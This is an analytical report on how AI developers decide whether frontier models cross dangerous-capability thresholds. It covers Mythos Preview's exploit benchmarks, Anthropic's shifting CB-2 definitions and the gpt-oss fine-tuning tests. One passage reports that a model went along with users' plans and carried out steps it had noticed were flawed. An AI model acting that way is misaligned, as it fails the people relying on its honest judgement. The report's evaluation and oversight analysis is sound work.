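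The amount of text a model may process has a similar effect. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, limits each task in one set of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the Institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. On its longer simulations it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving with more.

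Developers can anticipate jumps of this kind by testing a model with better tools and larger budgets than they plan to offer, though the jump is still real for the public and for anyone defending a network.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent recent candidate for a real jump is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The company said the model showed "a leap" in finding and exploiting flaws. In May, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the model's ability to build working attacks on known flaws "a step-change over previous frontier models". The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*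 (2026) described the model more cautiously, as "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The table compares its results with those of other models. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are academic tests in which a model must turn known, already repaired flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress. The Institute's 32-step simulation imitates an attack on a company network, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

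| Measure | Comparison | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step simulation | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22 |
| Complete runs of that simulation, out of 10 | 0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3, and 6 with a newer version |
| ExploitBench score, with partial credit | 40.7 (GPT-5.5) | 57.2 |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 (all other models in the same set-up) | 21 |
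| ExploitGym flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 157 |

The partial-credit scores come from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, and Cheng and colleagues report the counts of successful exploits. The partial-credit scores show a solid gain, but the complete successes look close to an ability that other models lacked. However, one company got 2 of the 41 complete successes by running another model inside the company's proprietary software.

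The network simulation illustrates the ten-step argument with real results. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a reliability of about 0.953 per step, and an average of 22 would imply about 0.976. Complete runs would then occur about 22% and 46% of the time, respectively, so a gain of little more than two percentage points per step would double the rate of complete success. The observed rates, 0 in 10 and 3 in 10, are lower, probably because models get stuck at particular hard steps.

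Ten runs per model is also a small sample. If the two models had been equally good, Mythos Preview would have had all three successes by luck about one time in ten. The newer version's six successes are much less likely to be luck. That version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier Mythos version had failed to complete it. The Institute concluded that notable jumps don't always need a new model release. A record of one verdict per release would miss this jump because it happened between two versions of the same model.

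Comparing two models doesn't show whether progress broke from its trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI says some commentators had seen little difference between the two models because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and because several of the tests were so near their maximum that they couldn't show a large gap.

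The Institute's own series also suggests that some jumps are real. It tracks the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both greatly exceeded the faster trend. The Institute could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend. Its measurements are also imprecise for the longest tasks, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

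Other series show no break. Anthropic also measures how much simulated money a model can steal by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital currency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, but Cheng and colleagues note that it fits the exponential trend Anthropic's models have followed since Opus 4.5, in which the amount stolen doubles every 0.7 months. In software engineering, a broader skill, the Institute calculated from METR's results that task length was doubling every 4.2 months with Mythos Preview excluded and every 4 months with it included.

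The case for a jump is also much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. When Project Glasswing began, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose above their 2025 level, by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI thinks the surge may partly reflect spending. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

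*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested this more directly by giving other models the exact file that contained a known flaw. They could rediscover one of the publicly linked flaws in a modest number of attempts, but four others remained hard even though the models didn't have to search for the right file, so spending doesn't explain those four.

Several people have argued that the arrival of serious hacking ability should not have been a surprise. SecureBio wrote that it "should not have come as such a shock", though it accepted that the exact timing was hard to predict. Test results support this view. No model could complete the Institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, with other models improving in between. On ExploitBench, every model tested could trigger the flaws, and models from Claude Opus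 4.6 onwards had begun to make progress on the next stages. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for Project Glasswing, expected Mythos to look "quite dumb" beside newer models within a year.

There was no comparable jump in biology. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the model scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both scores are far above the expert baseline. On the long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94%, only slightly better than Opus 4.6.

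## The view that a verdict is a decision and not a measurement

On this view, a company's verdict on dangerous capability is a yes or a no because the company must decide whether to turn on stronger safeguards, and people who complain that the verdict hides the shape of growth have mistaken its purpose. Similarly, a town closes its flood barrier whenever the river reaches three metres because the crew needs a rule for when to act. Anyone who wants to know how fast the water rose can look up the gauge readings.

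The defence works only if the verdict determines what the company does and the measurements are public. Anthropic's verdict met the first condition in May 2025, when a single announcement covered its doubts about Claude Opus 4 and the new protections. By June 2026, however, the company was adding protections against novel weapons to a model it had judged to be below the novel-weapons threshold.

### Why a company would fix the line in advance

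According to its post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic built the original 2023 version on conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. The dangers did not exist yet but could emerge quickly, and a conditional promise lets people commit before they agree on how near the danger is. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever help to make a weapon can readily sign up, because they expect the condition never to be met.

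Committing to a standard early also leaves a company fewer excuses. A company that sets its standard after seeing the results is judging a finished product with a launch date, and it can usually find something reassuring. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of ten independent tests has a 10% chance of missing this. If the company can choose afterwards which test counts, it will have a reassuring result to cite 65% of the time. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see the data for much the same reason.

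Anthropic hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launch, and it believes this worked. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

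Finally, outsiders can catch a company breaking an if-then promise if they can see both whether the condition was met and whether the company did what it promised. In practice, they have often depended on the company to tell them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its ASL-3 filters had not run on contractors' conversations until April of that year. Anyone who relied on the May 2025 announcement would have believed for eleven months that the filters were on everywhere.

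The "if" half of the promise had also become less definite. Anthropic's first policy specified particular tests in advance, but the company dropped them in October 2024. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff instead had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. When Opus 4 arrived, the policy had fixed only a one-sentence description of the danger in advance. Dropping the predefined tests was a sensible response to poor tests, but it weakened the protection against excuses.

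### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic reviewed how the if-then approach had worked. It said the pre-set levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave the "zone of ambiguity" in biology as its example.

The ambiguity did little to stop the policy from guiding Anthropic's own decisions, because the company could turn on the safeguards as a precaution and carry on. But Anthropic had also wanted to go to governments and competitors with evidence when a model reached a threshold, and ask them to act too. A company can reasonably restrict its own product because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, but that is a poor argument for restricting everyone else's. Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for collective action.

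Anthropic had met a similar problem with another danger, the automation of AI research. In its log of policy changes, it wrote on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for this danger, but that confidently ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is still an if-then promise, but the condition is a comparison with an existing model, which is much easier to check than a level of ability described in words.

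Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, kept the thresholds but relied on them less. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and explains how their abilities, the possible attacks and the safeguards combine into an overall level of risk. Anthropic also separated the protections it will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it stopped implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risk acceptably low.

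Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, mainly because of the pause, but became more positive after studying it more closely. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or a halt. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends verdicts as decisions, because the heavy consequences that make the promise more meaningful also make it harder to trust a verdict that a model is below the threshold.

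They also thought that if a verdict led a company to pause, the pause would be a credible signal of serious danger. A Risk Report that found the danger unacceptably high but still justified releasing the model would not, in their view, provoke the same reaction. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an escape clause in the old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. On balance, they preferred that the company be honest about these constraints rather than make commitments it wouldn't keep.

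Their remaining worry is that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review only for a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and only if the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, that the Trust had not done so.

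When a developer publishes the reasoning behind a verdict, outside reviewers can check whether it supports the verdict, which they can't do if only the verdict is published. Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion.

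### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra filters, while Claude Mythos 5 had some filters lifted and was for a small number of vetted partners. This case is the fullest example of a verdict near a threshold, because Anthropic published the evidence on both sides.

CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, is similar to the CBRN-3 threshold of 2025. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as over CB-1, as it had many earlier models, and said it would do so by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary".

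A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. With the model's help, a well-resourced team would have to be able to complete the whole path from design to release without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whom it would otherwise need. In footnotes, Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number, and describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. It compares the result with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

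The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the teams had a biologist who specialised in plant disease, and two of the three teams without one beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

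Six teams are too few to show whether the model erased the specialists' advantage. If it had, and chance alone had ordered the teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result fits that explanation, but it would also be unsurprising if the specialists had kept a small advantage.

Anthropic cited two other signs. In a test of whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly, earlier models did worse when given misleading data to learn from, but Mythos 5 did not. Experts who probed the model for weapons-related help called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

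On the other side, the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it favoured overly complicated designs. It also had poor strategic judgement: it went along with whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes carrying out steps in which it had noticed flaws, and it underestimated how errors compound over a long project. In a trial in which five teams planned a catastrophic attack, every plan had critical gaps.

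Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed the model "near the border". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

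Anthropic then added protections aimed at CB-2 anyway. New filters restricted advanced biological research on Fable 5 and, in the company's apps, sent blocked requests to an older, less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

Two later models received the same pair of verdicts. The table uses the documents Anthropic published with Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

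| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Biology filters on the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | treated as over | under, "near the border" | expanded |
| Opus 5 (summer 2026) | treated as over | under | narrower |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | treated as over | under, "with some uncertainty" | expanded |

Someone who knew only the verdicts could not tell which models had the expanded filters. This undermines the defence that verdicts are decisions, at least for CB-2. The company decided whether to expand the filters based on how close it thought each model was to the threshold, and the yes/no verdict left that out.

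The verdict also stayed the same on the other side of the CB-1 threshold, although Anthropic's estimate of the danger rose slightly. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, the company described the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" for the earlier Mythos Preview and "low but still not negligible" for Mythos 5.

### How firm the later verdict was

Between June and September the evidence on novel weapons changed little. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a modest improvement on its predecessors. It repeated the rice exercise with five teams, and this time the two specialist teams did slightly better on average than the three generalist ones, though the graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model equally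 helpful or less helpful. One of three chemists gave it zero out of four for usefulness, while the other two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach CB-2, but they were uneasy about how Anthropic had reached that verdict. The verdict depended heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other dangers, but reported no independent assessment of its biological and chemical abilities.

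They had a point about the ratings. When three chemists' scores range from zero to three on a four-point scale, replacing one chemist can change the average by a full point. The company could have reached the same verdict with different experts, but readers can't estimate how likely that was.

### A threshold reworded two weeks earlier

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 shortly before it had to apply the new definition to Mythos 5. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May 2026, and the company released the model on 9 June. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes the earlier wording as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording, which Anthropic called a clarification, requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists.

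Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and materially improve their chances of success. That finding would have been strong evidence that the model crossed the threshold if the threshold had been about helping experts rather than replacing them.

This doesn't prove that the rewording decided the verdict, and Anthropic applied extra protections without waiting for a positive verdict. But CB-2 verdicts from before and after 26 May are answers to different questions, so they aren't successive points on one scale.

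Version 3.4, which took effect in July, left the novel-weapons threshold unchanged but revised the one for automated research, which Anthropic had already revised in April. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". As models approach a threshold described in words, the company finds cases that the words don't settle, and it has to decide what they mean when the answer has immediate consequences.

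### Why the answer leans towards "not crossed"

CB-2 describes an end state in which a team can get from an idea to a working weapon. Testers need evidence about every stage to show that a model has reached that state, but a single stage at which the model falls short, or at which they can't tell whether it does, is enough to show that it hasn't.

The formula for chains of steps applies to evidence as well as to attacks. Suppose the path has ten stages, and testers are 90% sure that the model is good enough at each. If their doubts about the stages are independent, they should be only 35% sure that it is good enough at all ten, so they would have to answer "probably not crossed" despite being nearly convinced about each stage. If the doubts are linked, for instance because they all come from distrust of the same tests, the figure could be as high as 90%.

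The gap is permanent because nobody can responsibly build a novel weapon to find out whether a model's design works. Anthropic listed its inability to test the model's designs among the limitations it weighed when it placed Mythos 5 under CB-2. Under the rule-out burden that the company used in 2025, the same limitation would have counted the other way, since a company that can't test a design can't show that it would fail.

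Anthropic therefore used two burdens of proof for one model. It treated Mythos 5 as over CB-1 unless compelling evidence showed otherwise, and as under CB-2 despite serious evidence on both sides. The same doubts would have put the model over the first threshold but under the second. This lean does not require bad faith, but it pushes in the same direction as the incentive that Williams and Freund described.

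There is a reasonable case for being strict at the higher threshold. The weaknesses Anthropic found are real obstacles, since a team that needs original ideas gets little from a model that rarely produces any. A company that announced a new class of weapon on thin evidence would lose credibility and might cut off useful medical research. But a "no" verdict also has consequences under the current policy.

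Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses CB-2 make a strong argument that the model will not make attackers, including those who steal it, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If one of its own models crossed CB-2, Anthropic would have to discuss in its Risk Report whether it met that standard. With Mythos 5, it admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted abilities, for example by theft. Anthropic's own promised response to CB-2 was mostly in place already, because it consists of extending protections like ASL-3 to more kinds of request and giving policymakers recommendations for early detection. The "no" verdict mainly spared Anthropic from having to say publicly that a model had crossed CB-2 without the recommended security.

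### Warning levels before the line

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would describe partial progress at one bottleneck, and a company would decide beforehand which protections to apply at that level. The triggers would be measurable, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. Evidence of progress short of the end state would then be a reason to act, and a company that did not act would have to explain why.

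Anthropic's rice exercise could supply such a trigger if the company agreed to expand the biology filters once generalist teams using the model do as well as specialist teams. Mythos 5 would have met this rule in June. Mythos 5.1 is harder to judge, because the specialists scored slightly higher but the graders could not tell the two groups apart. Whether it met the rule would depend on how many teams must take part and how small a difference counts as equal performance, so the company would need to state both.

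Measurable triggers also become outdated quickly, which is why Anthropic abandoned its predefined tests in 2024. By September 2026 it planned to retire a test of whether models could design DNA that evades DNA sellers' checks, because it doubted that a good score meant the design would work. A warning level tied to that test would have needed replacing. Someone would have to revise the warning levels regularly and publish the reasons, or they would have the same flexibility that undermined the thresholds.

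Google DeepMind has used a simpler version of the idea. Its safety framework pairs each capability threshold, which it calls a critical capability level, with an alert threshold that a model should reach first. In its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the first cybersecurity level but had not reached the level itself. It thought a revised model might do so within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for the first level covering biological and other such weapons, and Google added precautions.

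An alert allows three results instead of two, and the middle one warns the public before a model reaches the level. But once a model has passed the alert, further gains don't change the result until a model reaches the level. According to Google's documents, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 also passed the cybersecurity alert without reaching the level. Three models over most of a year therefore had the same status, although Google reported that the last was better at hacking than the one before it. Several spaced-out alerts would have shown more of that improvement.

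### Open weights

The case for yes/no verdicts assumes that the decision is yes or no. This is only partly true for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can respond to a graded judgement with graded restrictions. For example, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5, offered vetted users more access, redirected some requests to an older model and could adjust each of these measures later.

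Releasing an open-weight model is a yes/no choice. Anyone can download the trained parameters, remove the model's refusals with further training and run it without supervision. The developer can't add a filter afterwards or take the model back if a test turns out to be misleading.

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025 with two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers asked how dangerous a skilled adversary could make the larger model, which is a better question than how it behaves on release. They tried to produce the worst case themselves, using what they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

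Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High, and released it. The company also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version.

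The study included graded comparisons with other models as well as a verdict, but the verdict "below High" didn't show how far below the threshold the model was. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had described its models of that period as "on the cusp" of High in biology. A model somewhat weaker than o3 might have been well below the threshold or quite near it.

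For a permanent decision, this distance matters more than the verdict. In the earlier example, where the threshold is 60, a model that scores 20 and one that scores 55 are both below it. If better software tools later add ten points to each, only the second crosses the threshold. A company that hosts the second model can respond with new filters, but a company that has released the model's parameters can do nothing. OpenAI could not have given the distance in points, because its definition of High isn't numerical. But it could have estimated how much ability outsiders might add after release, and how much it would take to change the verdict.

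Comparing each new model with existing open models can catch a sudden jump, but it will miss steady growth unless someone also checks the total score against a fixed threshold. Suppose each release scores five points higher than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after eight releases the best open model has gained 40 points without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

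## What the scores did at the two designations of 2025

The three views differ first on whether the measurements jumped when the verdicts did. Anthropic and OpenAI published enough in 2025 to check this, since each reported results for the model it designated, the one before it, and the one that followed within three months. Anthropic's scores rose sharply on some tests and hardly at all on others, while most of OpenAI's stayed where they were.

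### Anthropic's four models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. In May, it released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3 on the same day. Opus 4.1 followed in August, also under ASL-3. The scores for Opus 4.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), and the others come from the document it published with the two May models.

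| Test, with Anthropic's line | Sonnet 3.7 (ASL-2) | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Opus 4 (ASL-3) | Opus 4.1 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift (2.8 or less is acceptable) | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 | not run |
| Long virology task 1 (under 0.50 reassuring, over 0.80 worrying) | below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Long virology task 2 (same lines) | below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
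| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 (27) | 18 | 17 | 17 | not reported |
| Virology Capabilities Test (expert baseline, 22.1%) | above the line | above, but under Sonnet 3.7 | slightly over Sonnet 3.7 | not reported |
| Creative biology (no fixed line) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Opus 4 crossed only two of the lines that Anthropic had set for the CBRN-3 threshold, the upper mark on the first virology task and the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that expert baseline. Opus 4 fell ten questions short of the line on the weapons questions. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory work, it matched or beat the human baseline in three of the four parts, but Anthropic's line required all four. Anthropic would not have made its May announcement if it had waited for a model to cross the lines on most of its tests.

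The large gains came on long tasks that resemble real work, namely the planning trial and the virology tasks. Scores on the question sets moved little. However, Opus 4 did only about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on a group of computational biology tasks that also gave the model software tools.

The three models scored 0.41, 0.37 and 0.45 on Creative biology, which asks about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. The scores lay within each other's margins of roughly 0.08 to 0.10, but Anthropic counted this as only weak evidence that nothing had changed, because on a test like this "gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds". This is the opposite of the worry that verdicts make slow growth look sudden, because a company that compares each model only with the last may see no step large enough to act on.

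Opus 4.1 added little new evidence. Anthropic's policy required full testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested, meaning either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily but no new human trial, and kept the precautionary designation. Some differences between the scores of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are no bigger than the differences between two reports on Opus 4. Anthropic gave Opus 4's creative biology score as 0.45 in May and 0.47 in August, while Opus 4.1 scored 0.48. In August it also corrected an error affecting two parts of its May results on evading DNA sellers' checks.

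### The planning trial

The planning trial mattered most, because it was the only test that measured uplift directly. Anthropic argues that a quiz score is not enough to judge what a model adds to biological risk. Two recruitment firms supplied the participants, in groups of eight to ten, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

Anthropic reported average scores of 25% (±13 points) for the control group, 42% (±11) for the Sonnet 4 group, and 63% (±13) for the Opus 4 group. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans written with Opus 4.

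Before the trial, Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and Opus 4's 2.53 was within that limit. Under the plain rule from the six-model example, both models would have received a "no" in the trial.

Anthropic had good reason, though, to call Opus 4's result too close to dismiss. Opus 4's group would have needed to average 70% to reach an uplift of 2.8 over the controls, who averaged 25%. But if the controls had averaged 22%, the group's actual score would have put the uplift above 2.8. The average of a control group of eight to ten people can easily be three points higher or lower by chance.

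The result also depended on how Deloitte graded the plans. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong in February, gives Sonnet 3.7's uplift as about 2.1. Deloitte later updated its grading scheme, which lowered the figure to 1.53. That drop of almost 0.6 is more than three times the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was 1.0 higher than Sonnet 3.7's on the new scheme, which is the fair comparison. Compared with the February figure, the gain would appear to be only about 0.4.

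Epoch AI found it unclear where this threshold of 2.8 and the upper threshold of 5 came from, and noted that Anthropic had not published the grading scheme. It accepted that Anthropic might be justified in withholding some details that could help an attacker, but thought this unlikely to explain all the omissions. It also pointed out that trials of this kind usually cover only one company's models. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

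### Opposite verdicts on the same day

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are a natural experiment because the same company put both through the same tests, released them on the same day and gave them opposite verdicts. If the scores determined the verdicts, the two models' scores should differ by more than the margins of error.

Whether they do depends on what the "±" in the trial results means, and Anthropic doesn't define it. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differed, or a 95% margin on the group's average. It could also be the standard error, the typical amount by which the average would change if Anthropic repeated the trial with new people. If the gap between two groups is more than about two standard errors, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

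The table works out each reading, assuming nine people per group. The ranges for uplift come from a standard approximation for ratios:

95% range = uplift × or ÷ e^(1.96 × √(a² + b²))

Here a and b are the standard errors of the two groups' averages, each as a fraction of its average.

| What "±" might mean | Gap between the two models' groups | Sonnet 4's uplift | Opus 4's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
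| Standard deviation | 3.7 standard errors | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95% margin | 2.4 standard errors | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error | 1.2 standard errors | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

On the first reading, the trial supports both verdicts. Sonnet 4's whole range is below 2.8 and Opus 4's range extends past it, so a company that had to rule out the danger could clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4. On the second reading, people with Opus 4 did better than people with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4's range also extends past 2.8, so a company strictly required to rule out the danger could not have cleared either model. On the third reading, the trial doesn't reliably distinguish the two models. Either of the first two readings seems plausible for groups this small.

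The trial may also overstate the gap between the models, because Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

The virology tasks raise the same difficulty. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic correctly noted that Sonnet 4 was under the upper line of 0.80, but a rule-out test is supposed to use the lower line. Opus 4 scored 0.72 on the second task, also in the middle zone.

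Anthropic had other reasons for separating Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. Deloitte's staff questioned both models and found that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were also 0.28 apart on the first virology task, a large gap. The scores are fairly convincing evidence for ranking Opus 4 higher, since it was ahead on nearly every measure where scores changed, but they don't show that the two models fell on opposite sides of a threshold. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with two scores above the line Anthropic itself had set for reassurance.

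### What moved in Anthropic's case

Higher scores account for a good part of the step. With Deloitte's grading held constant, uplift rose from 1.53 to 2.53 between February and May, and Opus 4 did substantially better than Sonnet 3.7 on both virology tasks. Sonnet 4, released the same day as Opus 4, scored only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 and kept the old protections, so the scores explain why only Opus 4 got the new safeguards.

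The burden of proof, rather than the scores, explains why the verdict was a yes. Opus 4 was below the acceptable-risk line in the most direct test and crossed few of the other lines. A developer that needed positive evidence of danger would have released both models under ASL-2 on the same results.

The date of the designation depended mostly on when the safeguards were ready. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put them on its next most advanced model in any case, so it would probably have released Opus 4 under ASL-3 even if the model had scored no better than Sonnet 4. Anthropic said it did not wait because the closer models get to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side of it they are on.

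### OpenAI's three models

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* concluded that o3 did not reach High in any field, though several biology tests put OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold soon. ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3 but has more tools.

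The table covers OpenAI's own tests and those that SecureBio ran for it. Where OpenAI published a comparison without a figure, the table gives the comparison. The GPT-5 figures are for the gpt-5-thinking version.

| Test, with expert baseline | o3 (not High) | ChatGPT agent (treated as High) | GPT-5 (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (22.6%) | 42.0% | like o3 on 25 chosen questions | 41.4% |
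| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (30.8%) | 58.3% | below o3 on 10 chosen questions | 53.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (32.4%) | 49.2% | below o3 on 10 chosen questions | 48.0% |
| World-Class Biology, whole test | 44.1% | not reported | 47.6% |
| World-Class Biology, ten search-heavy questions | 1.5 right on average | 4 right | not reported |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge (80% for expert consensus) | below 80%, best of the models | below 80% | below 80% and below o3 |
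| Finding errors in published protocols (42% for the median expert) | below 42% | below 42%, best of the models | below 42% |

Only the row for the ten search-heavy questions shows a large gain. SecureBio picked these questions because they depended on a thorough search of the scientific literature and because o3 usually got them wrong, averaging 15% on them compared with 44% on the whole test. SecureBio designed the comparison to measure what better searching added, so it doesn't show how much the model gained across the whole test. If ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would have got four or more right about one time in twenty. The gain is probably real, but ten questions is a small sample.

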